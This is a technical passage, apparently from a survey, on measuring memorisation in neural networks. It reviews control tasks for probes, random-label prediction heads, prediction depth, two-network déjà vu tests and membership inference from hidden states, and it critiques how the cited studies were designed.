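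Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's two layers. A linear readout was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. On an untrained version of the network, its accuracy was 96.3% and its selectivity 20.6. These figures imply control accuracies of 75.7% for the untrained network, 71.2% for the first layer and 65.2% for the second. The readout was the same each time, so the differences must come from the codes. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the readout has to rely on other information about their part of speech.

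The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents control tasks as a baseline for any readout of a language model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to readouts that predict whether a hidden state, copied from one point in a model's written reasoning, will help the model solve a task directly. Earlier states succeed more often, so a readout could score well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 readouts beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

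In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the control labels are real sequences of labels attached to the wrong inputs. Readouts fitted to them stayed at the baseline. On one task, where the baseline was 50%, they scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while readouts of the real labels reached nearly 100%.

### Words the readout has not met

Control tasks show how much a readout could memorise, which may be more than it does memorise when the labels follow a rule. Rosa, Musil and Mareček proposed a test that uses only the real labels, in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020):

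1. Split the training sentences at random into two halves.
2. Fit the readout on the first half only.
3. Call a word "seen" if it occurs only in the first half, and "unseen" if it occurs only in the second.
4. Compare the readout's accuracy on seen and unseen words in a separate set of test sentences.

Words are split into two halves at random, so the halves are comparable. Otherwise, comparing familiar with unfamiliar test words would be misleading, because unfamiliar words are usually rarer. If the readout is more accurate on seen words, it must have memorised something about them.

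Rosa and colleagues applied the test to a network that translates Czech into English. They compared its word embeddings, which give a word the same code in every sentence, with its encoder outputs, which depend on context. The table gives accuracies on parts of speech.

| Codes and readout | Sentences used for fitting | Seen words | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, linear | 50 | 98.5% | 74.3% |
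| Word embeddings, linear | 30,000 | 93.5% | 88.0% |
| Word embeddings, one hidden layer | 30,000 | 98.4% | 94.2% |
| Encoder outputs, linear | 50 | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| Encoder outputs, linear | 30,000 | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| Encoder outputs, one hidden layer | 30,000 | 97.7% | 96.1% |

Memorisation was greatest when the codes identified the word directly and the readout had little training data. It disappeared only for a linear readout trained on the encoder outputs for the full set of sentences. A readout with a hidden layer still memorised a little from the same outputs.

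The test includes almost no common words, because a word in m training sentences has a probability of about (1/2)^m of falling entirely in the first half. For a word in ten sentences, that is about 1 in 1,000. Rosa and colleagues accept this for function words such as prepositions, which a network may have to treat as special cases anyway, but consider the shortage of ordinary nouns and verbs a weakness.

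### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the readout could learn them. If control accuracy therefore measures the readout alone, it should stay the same when the network's weights are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting*, using the language model GPT-2 and giving each word a random part of speech.

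They compared ordinary readouts with prompting, which uses no separate classifier. GPT-2 receives the sentence, the word in question and 200 fitted inputs that act as an instruction. The predicted label is the one whose marker GPT-2 assigns the highest probability as the next token.

| Method | Trained GPT-2, real task | Trained GPT-2, control | Random weights, real task | Random weights, control |
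|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Readout with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy fell for every method when the weights were random. The two measures of a readout's own memory gave opposite results for prompting. It had the lowest selectivity on the trained network, at 19.8 points, which suggests that it memorises most, but on random weights it scored barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it memorises least.

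GPT-2 was never trained on the random tags, so it could not have stored them. Training did make words easier to recognise from their codes, which helped the readouts store the tags. Voita and Titov propose a different remedy in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the codes. A readout that needs a large model or many examples to predict the labels uses more bits, so this measure penalises complexity without requiring the readout to be tuned for selectivity.

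### Random labels beside the normal task

Becker and colleagues set out to use this dependence on the network, which is a nuisance when measuring a readout. They attach an extra linear readout, which they call a random label prediction head, to an image classifier during training. Each training image keeps its true label for the normal task and also gets a random label that stays fixed throughout. Errors on the random labels change only the head's weights, so the network learns nothing from those labels.

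The main experiment used ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 12 blocks of layers that cuts images into patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The network trained for 90 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. There were 100,000 random labels, so about 13 images shared each one and a guess would be right once in 100,000 tries. A head on the last hidden layer eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels. Its accuracy began to rise just before the 20th pass, at about the time the network's training and test accuracies began to diverge.

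The idea comes from Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of possible models H can fit random labels. For m images and random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1, it is

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/m) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where h(xᵢ) is the model's output for image i. The measure is 1 if some model in H can fit any labelling and near 0 if none can do much better than guess. It appears in mathematical limits on how far test error can exceed training error. However, H normally contains every function the network could compute with different weights. A head on finished codes can only choose among linear functions of those codes, so it measures the complexity of a much smaller set.

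Becker and colleagues trained whole convolutional networks (WideResNet-16) of several widths on CIFAR-100 with random labels. The accuracy of these networks correlated strongly with that of heads trained to predict random labels from normally trained networks. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain answers) each lowered the heads' accuracy. Mixup did too, but the accuracy remained substantial even when mixup was strong.

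### Training time and depth

Low accuracy early in training might only mean that the head had too little time to learn. To check this, Becker and colleagues saved the network after every pass, froze it, and trained a new head from scratch on each saved version. All the new heads had the same starting weights, labels and amount of training. Like the normal head, they had low accuracy on the early versions, and they failed to fit the labels on the untrained version. Becker and colleagues conclude that the normal head's accuracy reflects what the network has memorised.

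They also placed a head after each of the 12 blocks. Accuracy was nearly 0% after the first block and increased with depth. They argue that the first block's output still contains plenty of detail about individual images, so the near-zero accuracy means the labels become predictable only once the network has formed more abstract features.

Becker and Risse (2024), in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, used an earlier version of the method that built each head from fresh copies of all the network's later layers. They tested VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 layers, using two random labels, so chance accuracy was 50%. Accuracy rose steeply when the heads began five to seven layers from the output instead of closer to it. These deeper heads fit random labels more easily from earlier codes, whereas linear heads on the transformer fit them more easily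 from later ones.

A head with more copied layers is also larger, and its size could explain the result. Becker and Risse tested this by widening heads that began three layers from the output, and found no significant improvement. This is evidence against width as the cause, but the heads that began earlier were also deeper and included convolutional layers.

The 2024 design also made the task easy because each class had its own heads, which only needed to sort that class's 500 training images. The last code of WideResNet-16-4, their main network, has 256 numbers. By Cover's theorem, a linear readout with a constant could fit two random labels to 500 such codes perfectly about 73% of the time, whatever the network had memorised. The actual heads had ten labels to choose from and reached nearly 100% accuracy.

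### Label count, head size and network width

A linear head has more weights when there are more possible labels. As Becker and colleagues increased the number of labels, accuracy first fell, because guessing became harder, and then rose as the head grew. They chose 10,000 labels for CIFAR-100 and 100,000 for ImageNet, which were enough to measure the network's memorisation with the head without excessive computation.

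With 768 numbers per code and 100,000 labels, the ImageNet head has 76.9 million parameters, close to the roughly 88 million in ViT-B/32 itself. Each random label takes 16.6 bits to specify, so the whole set takes about 21 million bits. The head has more than three parameters per bit, which is ample room to store the labels.

Becker and colleagues also tried giving every image its own label, and accuracy was higher. In this case, a linear head can always reach 100% if no two codes are identical. For image i with code hᵢ, set the weights of its label to hᵢ and the constant to −‖hᵢ‖²/2. The score of that label for any code h is then

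hᵢ · h − ‖hᵢ‖²/2 = ‖h‖²/2 − ‖h − hᵢ‖²/2

which is highest for the stored code closest to h. This head is the same as K-nearest-neighbours with k = 1 and each image's own code included. It would work on an untrained network too. If a trained head with unique labels falls short of 100% on distinct codes, the reason must be that its training did not find these weights, perhaps because the codes were very close together.

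The size of a linear head depends on the number of possible labels, so varying the two separately required a second layer in the head. With only ten possible labels, a head with a large enough hidden layer recovered far more of the random labels than a linear head could. In the test on CIFAR-100 subsets described earlier, the small head had 1,024 possible labels and succeeded only on small subsets. Becker and colleagues conclude that the head has to grow with the dataset.

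This creates a problem for one of their other comparisons. The head was more accurate on smaller fractions of ImageNet, which they take as a sign of stronger memorisation. But they kept the rest of the experiment the same, so the head had fewer labels to store with the same number of weights, which alone could have raised its accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, random-label accuracy rose with the width of WideResNet-16 until it reached 100%. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the network's greater capacity, but the size of the head could also explain it. The network's last code has 64 numbers at width 1 and 256 at width 4, so the head has more weights in a wider network. Shortening every code to the same length with a random projection would show how much of the rise remains when the head's size is fixed.

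### Almost no correlation with counterfactual memorisation

Becker and colleagues found only a weak correlation between random-label accuracy and counterfactual memorisation scores, although one might expect images with high scores to have high random-label accuracy if it measures memorisation of individual images. They trained 50 networks on CIFAR-100, calculated how often the head predicted each image's random label, and compared the results with the scores published by Feldman and Zhang. The correlation was 0.08, which is clearly different from zero with 50,000 images but accounts for less than 1% of the variation between them.

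Measurement noise cannot explain this, since repeated estimates of random-label accuracy correlated with each other at about 0.9. The distributions also differed, with two peaks for counterfactual scores and an approximately normal curve for random-label accuracy.

Becker and colleagues argue that counterfactual memorisation measures generalisation, because it depends on whether the other training images are enough to predict an image's label. Random labels are unrelated to an image's content, so generalisation can't help to predict them. On this view, the low correlation is expected, because the random-label head measures whether the network memorised an image, even if the other images were enough to predict its label.

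That explains why the two scores differ, but it doesn't show that the head measures memorisation. A photograph with unusual colours or composition may be easy to tell apart from the others in every network, even one that never trained on it. Its random-label accuracy would then be high in every repetition, producing the same stable scores.

### Penalising the head's success

Becker and colleagues also used the head to change the network. They added a penalty to the network's own training whenever the head predicted a random label correctly:

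penalty = λ × log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the head gives to the image's random label, and λ sets the strength of the term. Since log(1 − p) falls as p rises, minimising the term with the sign as printed would reward the head's success. The description and results make clear that the network instead learns codes from which the head can't predict the labels, while the head keeps trying to predict them.

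On ImageNet, the penalty raised ViT-B/32's test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%, and using ten heads with different random labels raised it to 69.2%. When the random labels changed after every pass, so that no head could learn them, accuracy did not improve. This is good evidence that the gain did not come from a side effect of adding the penalty.

On CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell instead. Some of the fall came from duplicates between the training and test sets, since it was smaller on ciFAIR-100. Becker and colleagues suggest that features of individual images are useful when a class has few examples, because the features those examples share may be accidental. In line with this, the penalty helped on ImageNet only with most of the training data. On a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images.

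When the penalty applied only to the head on the 12th block, random-label accuracy fell in blocks 10 to 12 but rose in blocks 2 to 6. Becker and colleagues interpret this as memorisation moving to earlier layers. They also found that true classes became easier to read from earlier blocks, and that test accuracy was higher at blocks 10 and 11 than at block 12. The network may therefore have moved much of its processing to earlier blocks, including whatever makes individual images easy to tell apart.

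Penalising block 8 alone shows more clearly that a low score does not mean the information is missing. At high penalty strength, random-label accuracy approached zero at block 8 but quickly recovered in later blocks. Those blocks receive only the output of block 8, so that output must still have contained the information needed to tell the images apart, even though the head at block 8 could not use it.

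When the penalty covered all 12 blocks, random-label accuracy was low after every block, but test accuracy did not improve. Heads inside the last four blocks still predicted some of the random labels. The pattern across layers was different in RoBERTa, a language model trained to classify questions by topic. Without a penalty, its random-label accuracy peaked at layer 7 and then declined. A penalty on the last layer lowered it at every layer.

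To check that the penalty had not just stopped one particular head from predicting the random labels, Becker and colleagues froze a penalised network and trained a new head on the same labels. The new head reached 14.65% accuracy, compared with about 70% without the penalty. However, the network had been trained to make those particular labels hard to predict. A new set of random labels would show whether the codes had become less specific to individual images in general.

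Two further experiments test memorisation more directly. When 10% of the ImageNet labels were false, the penalty lowered the network's accuracy on those labels but left it high on the correct ones. This suggests that making individual images harder to tell apart also makes false labels harder to fit. The second experiment used a membership inference attack, a classifier that guesses from the network's outputs whether an image was in its training set. The attack was right 64.3% of the time without the penalty and 62.3% with it, compared with 50% by chance. The penalty therefore removed only about a seventh of the attack's advantage over chance, although it removed most of the random-label accuracy. The comparison is indirect because the attack used the network's outputs rather than its hidden codes, but it suggests that much of the 70% had little to do with whether the network had trained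 on the images.

### What the class token holds after one block

The near-zero accuracy after the first block may depend on which of the block's output tokens the head received, and Becker and colleagues do not say which ones their heads used. Their main head sits beside the normal classification layer. In the original vision transformer, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), that layer reads only the class token, CLS, but averaging the patch tokens worked about as well with an adjusted learning rate, so a head could use either.

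If the heads read only CLS, a low score after one block is unsurprising. CLS starts as the same list of numbers for every image and can gain information about an image only from the patch tokens in each block. A head placed before the first block would therefore be at chance, however much the network had memorised. A head on CLS would also use none of the 37,632 numbers in the 49 patch tokens that ViT-B/32 has for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

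Studies of other vision transformers suggest that CLS changes slowly at first. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared what each token carries over unchanged from the previous layer with what the layer adds. In the first half of the network, CLS consisted mostly of what it carried over, while the patch tokens received much larger additions. The pattern reversed in the second half.

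Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, went further and isolated the CLS token from the patch tokens until the last of 12 blocks. The ViT-B/16 network still classified 78.61% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally. They conclude that CLS gathers information about the whole image mostly in the last block.

CLS may contain information before then. A researcher's online *lab notes* (2026) report that class information is present in the CLS tokens at layers throughout an ImageNet transformer, although the final output doesn't use it. Ghiasi and colleagues' experiment shows that the network can largely work without the earlier CLS tokens, but those tokens could still contain information. If Becker and colleagues' heads did read CLS, their rising accuracy before the last block shows that CLS already contained enough information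 to distinguish many images.

The check on the untrained network has the same weakness. With random weights, the CLS token may be almost identical for every image, and a head with limited training would then fail even if the patch tokens were easy to tell apart.

### Memorised or merely distinct

A head with 76.9 million adjustable numbers can store the random labels if the codes differ enough from one another. If we replaced ViT-B/32's code for each image with 768 random numbers, scaled so that each code had length 1, the codes would contain no memory of anything. We could then build a simple head by setting the weights for each random label to the sum of the codes of its roughly 13 images.

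An image's own code then adds exactly 1 to the score of its label. The other codes in the sum add random amounts with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The highest score among the 99,999 wrong labels is typically about 0.6, so the head would get about 99% of the images right, compared with 70% for the real head.

The same calculation reproduces the effect of network width. With 10,000 labels and 50,000 images, as in the CIFAR-100 experiments, this simple head would predict about 20% of the labels from random codes of 64 numbers and about 99% from random codes of 256 numbers.

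Training an image classifier spreads out its codes, because the network has to separate the classes. Features such as colour, pose and background can also separate images within a class. If these features separate new photographs equally well, they will give a high random-label score without the network having memorised any image. The network could also have given its training images especially distinctive codes, which would be memorisation. Becker and colleagues' experiments cannot distinguish these explanations, because they do not include a head fitted to images the network never saw.

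Holding out some of the random labels, as in the split test, does not help here. The labels never influenced the network, so a readout scored on held-out labels would be at chance under either explanation. The comparison has to be between images that the network did and did not train on:

1. Divide ImageNet's training images at random into halves A and B.
2. Train one network on A and another on B, with true labels.
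3. Freeze both networks and extract codes for all the images, without augmentation.
4. Draw new random labels, and fit a separate head to each half on each network, with the same number of labels and training steps.
5. For each half, subtract the head's accuracy on the network that did not train on it from its accuracy on the network that did.

If both accuracies were 70%, the score would reflect general features. If they were 70% and 20%, the 50-point difference would measure how much easier the network had made its training images to tell apart. Scoring each half on both networks prevents either half from gaining an advantage by having more varied photographs. The number of labels should be small enough to keep both accuracies below 100%, or a real difference could disappear.

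A quicker version would use an already trained network and compare 50,000 of its training images with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but any difference in how the two sets of images were collected could affect the result.

To find out what the first block contains, a researcher could fit heads to CLS, to the average patch token and to all the patch tokens together. They should standardise each set of codes, then project it to the same length so that the heads have the same number of weights, and continue fitting until accuracy stops improving. If the patch tokens gave a high score after one block and CLS did not, the rise with depth would mainly show when information reaches CLS. Fitting the same heads to the untrained network would show whether the readout fails before training for the same reason.

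## Measuring memorisation of single examples

An accuracy averaged over thousands of images does not show which of them a network has memorised. Readouts can give a result for each image, such as the layer at which the labels of its nearest neighbours begin to match the network's final answer. On its own, this layer shows how hard the image is to classify. To find out whether the network memorised the image, researchers must compare the result with one from a network that never trained on that image.

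### Prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues define an image's prediction depth as the earliest layer from which K-nearest-neighbours always agrees with the network's final answer. They compute it as follows:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and store their codes at the input, after each main layer, and at the softmax, where the network gives its class probabilities.
2. At each of these positions, classify the image by a vote among its 30 nearest stored codes.
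3. Start at the softmax and move back towards the input for as long as the vote matches the network's final answer.
4. Record the number of the last position that matched, counting the input as 0.

In VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers, the depth ranges from 0 to 14. In fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the vote at the softmax differs from the network's answer and the image gets no depth. Misclassified images can have a depth because the votes only have to match the network's answer, even if it is wrong. Images that the network never trained on can also have a depth.

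In an invented example, a network has four hidden layers. One photograph shows an ordinary frog with the correct label, and another shows a frog labelled "truck". The last column shows the votes for the mislabelled photograph in a network that did not train on it.

| Position | Ordinary frog | Frog labelled "truck" | Same mislabelled frog, left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | deer | truck | truck |
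| 1 | frog | frog | frog |
| 2 | frog | frog | frog |
| 3 | frog | frog | frog |
| 4 | frog | truck | frog |
| 5 (softmax) | frog | truck | frog |
| Network's answer | frog | truck | frog |
| Prediction depth | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The ordinary frog has a depth of 1. For the mislabelled frog, the votes match the network's answer at positions 5 and 4 but not at positions 3 to 1, so its depth is 4. The match at the input does not count because of the mismatches in between. The network that did not train on this photograph classifies it as a frog, and the depth falls to 1.

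With 30 votes, including a training image's own code changes the result only when the vote is close, but leaving it out is still safer.

### Results from 250 networks per dataset

Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet18, VGG16 and a perceptron with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. For each of the 12 combinations of architecture and dataset, they trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the training images, so each image was in the training set of about 225 networks and left out of about 25.

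In ResNet18, the average depth was smallest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which matches how hard these datasets seem. The depth of individual images was similar across networks with different starting weights. It was also more similar between the two convolutional architectures than between either of them and the perceptron.

Depth also predicted how much networks would agree about an image they had not trained on. When the depth was small, nearly all of them gave the same answer. As the depth increased, the lowest agreement fell linearly, and the answer depended more on the starting weights and the choice of training images. An image's depth in a single network was enough to predict the agreement among 24 others. But almost every network gave the same wrong answer for some images with small depths.

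In a separate experiment, Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised. The mislabelled images tended to have neighbours from their original class in the early layers, but the neighbours' vote shifted to the false labels in later layers. During training, the network's predictions for these images also shifted from the original class to the false label, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

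These results suggest that memorised false labels usually have large depths, which agrees with the earlier experiments, where readouts recovered random labels only near the output. Both have the same limitation, because the weights that produce a label may be in earlier layers than the one where it becomes readable.

### Depth with and without training on the image

An image's depth can differ greatly between networks that trained on it and networks that did not. Baldock and colleagues use its average depth in each group to describe four extreme kinds of image, with examples from the bird class in CIFAR-10.

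| Depth when left out | Depth when trained on | Kind of image | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Small | Large | Looks like a different class | Birds flying against a blue background, which resemble aeroplanes |
| Large | Small | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| Large | Large | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

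A mislabelled image usually looks like it belongs to a class other than the one on its label. A network that has not trained on the image settles on the class it resembles within a few layers, while a network that has trained on it needs many layers to group it with other images that share its given label.

For the 100 images that were most ambiguous without their labels, ResNet18 was right only 25% of the time when it had not trained on them. A K-nearest-neighbours readout at the fourth layer was right 98% of the time. Much of this gain follows from how Baldock and colleagues chose the images. They chose images with a small depth in training, which means that each image's neighbours in early layers already had its label. If leaving out one image changes those layers very little, the readout will find the same neighbours and give the same label. Choosing images this way requires training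 on them with their labels, so the method cannot identify new images on which to trust the early layer.

### Why depth measures difficulty

Unclear or unusual images can have large depths even if the network never trained on them, so a large depth does not show that the network memorised an image.

A memorised image can also have a small depth. For example, Baldock and colleagues chose the 100 ambiguous images partly because their depth in training was small. If the networks classified these images correctly whenever they trained on them, the images' counterfactual memorisation scores would average about 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is high.

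The training method also affects a prediction's depth. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 to tell horses from deer, using 4,096 images. One version used very small updates and an error measure that produced no further change once the network's answer was correct. The readouts were barely better than those of an untrained network, and the training images formed clear groups only in the last layers, so many predictions had large depths even though the images were the same as in the usual method. This network was also less accurate, at 69.5% compared with 87.6% for the usual method.

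The 250 networks would allow a direct estimate of counterfactual memorisation, by comparing networks that trained on a given image with networks that did not. With about 25 networks that did not train on the image, the standard error of their share of correct answers would be at most about 0.1. Prediction depth in a single network does not provide this comparison.

### Comparing two networks

The background test by Meehan and colleagues, described earlier, provides this comparison. A readout predicts an image's main object from a piece of its background, once with network A, which trained on the image, and once with network B, which did not. The piece is the largest that does not overlap the box around any marked object. About 150,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images have such boxes, and Meehan and colleagues divided these images equally between the two networks' training sets. They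 also swapped the networks' roles and averaged the results. Each image has one of four outcomes.

| | Network B guesses correctly | Network B guesses wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Network A guesses correctly** | Correlated | Memorised |
| **Network A guesses wrongly** | Misrepresented | Unassociated |

The difference in accuracy between the two networks equals the share of memorised images minus the share of misrepresented ones, because correlated images add equally to both accuracies. VICReg memorised over 15% of the images and misrepresented under 5%, which gave the estimate of at least 10%.

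Two photographs of dams show the difference between memorisation and correlation. In one, the background contained a concrete structure, and both networks placed the background near other dams. In the other, the background was only water. The network trained on this photograph placed the water near dams, while the network that had not trained on it placed the water near sea turtles and submarines.

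But comparing one pair of networks isn't enough to show that a particular image was memorised. If chance also puts up to 5% of all images in the "memorised" group, it could account for about a third of that group. The networks also have different starting weights and no training images in common, so the image in question is not the only reason their guesses differ. Repeating the test with many pairs would give a more reliable score for each image, as in Feldman and Zhang's counterfactual method.

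Agreement among the neighbours helps identify the clearest cases. For the 1% of images with the strongest agreement, nearly 95% of VICReg's predictions were correct.

The score also depends on the layer. Meehan and colleagues mostly used codes from the projector, a small network that helps in training but is usually removed afterwards. Codes from the main network gave a considerably lower score, but the researchers could still reconstruct some training images from them. When they trained VICReg further to classify the images it had already trained on, the score fell over the first few passes, then rose almost to its original value by the 20th.

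*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compares this background test with a different memorisation score and finds that the test gives much higher values for masked autoencoders than for other self-supervised methods. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of images, which may strengthen the connection between a background and its object. A second masked autoencoder should also learn any connection that holds for images in general, so comparing the two networks should remove it and leave only connections specific to the training image.

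### Replacing the second network

The two-network test is impractical for most published models, because their developers trained them on all the available images and a second training run is expensive. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) replace network B with a simpler classifier that predicts the object directly from the background. They train it on different images from the ones they test, so it can't succeed by memorising those.

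One of their classifiers is a ResNet50. Another, called naive Bayes, uses a list of the things that an object detector finds in the background. It estimates the probability of class t as

P(t | background) = P(t) × Π P(oₖ | t) / P(oₖ)

where the product covers each detected thing oₖ. Suppose, using invented figures, that one image in 1,000 shows a dam. Water is six times as common in the backgrounds of dams as in backgrounds generally, and concrete is 25 times as common. If the detector finds both, the estimated probability of a dam is 0.001 × 6 × 25 = 15%. The formula assumes that, within a class, the presence of one thing does not affect the probability of another.

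Kokhlikyan and colleagues used 300,000 ImageNet images to train the classifiers, another 300,000 to measure memorisation and 500,000 to find neighbours. With the ResNet50 as the reference, VICReg and Barlow Twins had overall memorisation scores close to those from the two-network test. DINO's scores were much lower on both tests.

The results for individual images were less consistent. The reference models agreed on only about 40% of images, so an image could count as memorised with one reference and not with another. A weak reference also exaggerates memorisation because it misses ordinary connections between backgrounds and objects. When naive Bayes used more of the detected things, its predictions improved and the memorisation score fell.

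The test that takes less compute made it possible to measure published models trained on all of ImageNet. These models scored lower than the same kinds of model trained on 300,000 images, which Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute to the larger training set. Meehan and colleagues had found that training-set size made almost no difference between 100,000 and 500,000 images. Size may matter only for larger sets, but the published models may also have differed in other training settings.

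Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, extended the two-network test to models trained on captioned images. Their readout uses a caption to predict which objects appear in the image. In the version that needs less compute, Kokhlikyan and colleagues replace the second model with an existing text model that finds similar captions in a public collection.

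### Reading membership from the layers

Other readouts test directly whether an example was in the training set, a task called membership inference. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018), in *Déjà Vu*, were the first, as far as they knew, to attempt this from a network's intermediate layers. They used half of ImageNet as public data. They trained ResNet-101 and VGG-16 on about 590,000 images from the other half (the members) and held out 50,000 more from that half as non-members.

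The final layers of each network were removed, and replacements were trained on the public images. The replacements were not trained on any of the members or non-members, so any difference between the two groups had to come from the layers below.

A simple test counts an image as a member if the network classifies it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

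This test therefore measures only the gap between training and test accuracy. For the complete ResNet-101 trained without augmentation, it was right 76.3% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 52.6 points. Another test, which counted an image as a member if the network's error on it was below a threshold, was right 90.4% of the time.

The table gives the accuracy of membership inference, with results from the threshold test for the complete networks. Chance is 50%.

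| Augmentation in training | Layers replaced | ResNet-101 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| None | Output layer | 73.4% | 74.8% |
| None | Last block | 53.1% | 51.7% |
| Flips and crops | None | 68.0% | 64.3% |
| Flips and crops | Output layer | 60.8% | 58.5% |
| Flips and crops | Last block | 52.9% | 53.2% |

The last block is the fourth stage of ResNet-101 or the fully connected layers of VGG-16. With the last block replaced, the remaining layers gave only a slight indication of membership. This indication was probably not due to chance, because with 50,000 images in each group the standard deviation would be about 0.16 points. But even the best result with replaced layers would mean misjudging a quarter of individual images.

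### When the two groups differ

Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) later applied the same idea to language models in *LUMIA*. They averaged the hidden states of each text at every layer of Pythia and GPT-Neo models, and fitted a small classifier to tell members from non-members. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

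On WikiMIA, a widely used collection of Wikipedia texts, the readout by Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.99 at its best layer. However, WikiMIA's members date from before 2017 and its non-members from after the start of 2023, so a readout can separate them by subject or style even if the network has memorised nothing. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier classifier that used only the texts' word counts and identified 94.7% of the members while wrongly including 5% of the non-members. In the comparison by Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, another method that used only the text had an AUC of 0.987, almost the same as their readout.

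On a set of arXiv papers separated by date, the hidden-state readout scored 0.93, compared with 0.684 for the text-only method. This is also weak evidence of memorisation, because hidden states capture subject and style far better than simple text features do, and so could separate the groups better even in a model trained on neither.

Matching the sources of the two groups helps, but filtering the data can make the groups differ again. The MIMIR collection takes both groups from the same sources, then removes non-members that share too many short sequences of words with the training data. With the most lenient filter, the readouts of a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters had an AUC between 0.57 and 0.60 on six of the seven sources, and 0.77 on computer code from GitHub. On medical abstracts from PubMed, the AUC for the same model was 0.58 with this filter and 0.98 with the strictest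 one, presumably because the strictest filter left only non-member abstracts with unusual wording.

The scores near 0.57 may also be slightly too high, because Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report the score from the best layer. For these sources, each run tested about 200 texts per group, so chance alone gives the AUC a standard deviation of about 0.03. The highest AUC among dozens of layers would tend to be above 0.5 even without memorisation, although averaging three runs reduces this effect.

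Image collections have similar problems. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied simple classifiers to basic features of texts and images, without using the models under study, and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent collections it tested.

### Checking the groups without the network

Before fitting any readout to hidden states, researchers can check whether a classifier that sees only the text or images can tell members from non-members. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) requires this check and sets its limits in advance. When members and non-members came from different collections, the text-only AUC was about 0.95, and the comparison failed the check. When they came from the same collection, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.54. An AUC near 0.5 does not prove that the groups are the same, because hidden states may reveal differences that the simpler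 classifier misses.

A better check uses the same readout on another network. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models that make predictions from tables, repeats its test on a model trained on entirely different data. That model trained on neither group of examples, so any success in telling the groups apart must come from differences between them. Only the additional accuracy on the original model counts as evidence of training. Like the two-network test, this check compares the same examples in a model that trained on them and one that did not.

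### Assigning membership at random

Random assignment removes the problem at its source:

1. Collect the examples and remove duplicates.
2. Toss a coin for each example to decide whether it goes into the training set.
3. Train the network, then extract codes for all the examples.
4. Fit a readout to the codes and membership of some of the examples, and score it on the others.

Membership is then a random label, so the reasoning behind the split test applies. If training leaves no trace of membership in the codes, the expected AUC is 0.5, however much the texts differ in date or subject. Removing duplicates matters because a network trained on one copy of a text may respond to the other copy as it does to its training texts, even though that copy counts as a non-member.

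*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) defines memorisation as the causal effect of including an example in training, and points out that in a single training run, examples included together can influence each other's results. Several runs with new random assignments would separate these effects better, but they take a lot of compute for large models.

Wang and colleagues found a way to make a similar comparison with existing models. Developers usually shuffle the training texts, so texts used before and after a given point in training should differ only by chance. A copy of the model saved at that point has trained on the earlier texts but not the later ones. For a Pythia copy saved after 97,000 of 143,000 training steps, the text-only classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Six published membership inference methods had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with 70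 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none significantly above chance. These methods did not fit readouts to hidden states, so a readout might still detect something they missed.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead used members and non-members with similar wording and, where possible, similar dates and quality. The text-only AUC averaged 0.50. The best of 18 methods averaged 0.68 on OLMo 2 language models, with the highest scores on curated mathematics problems. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42.

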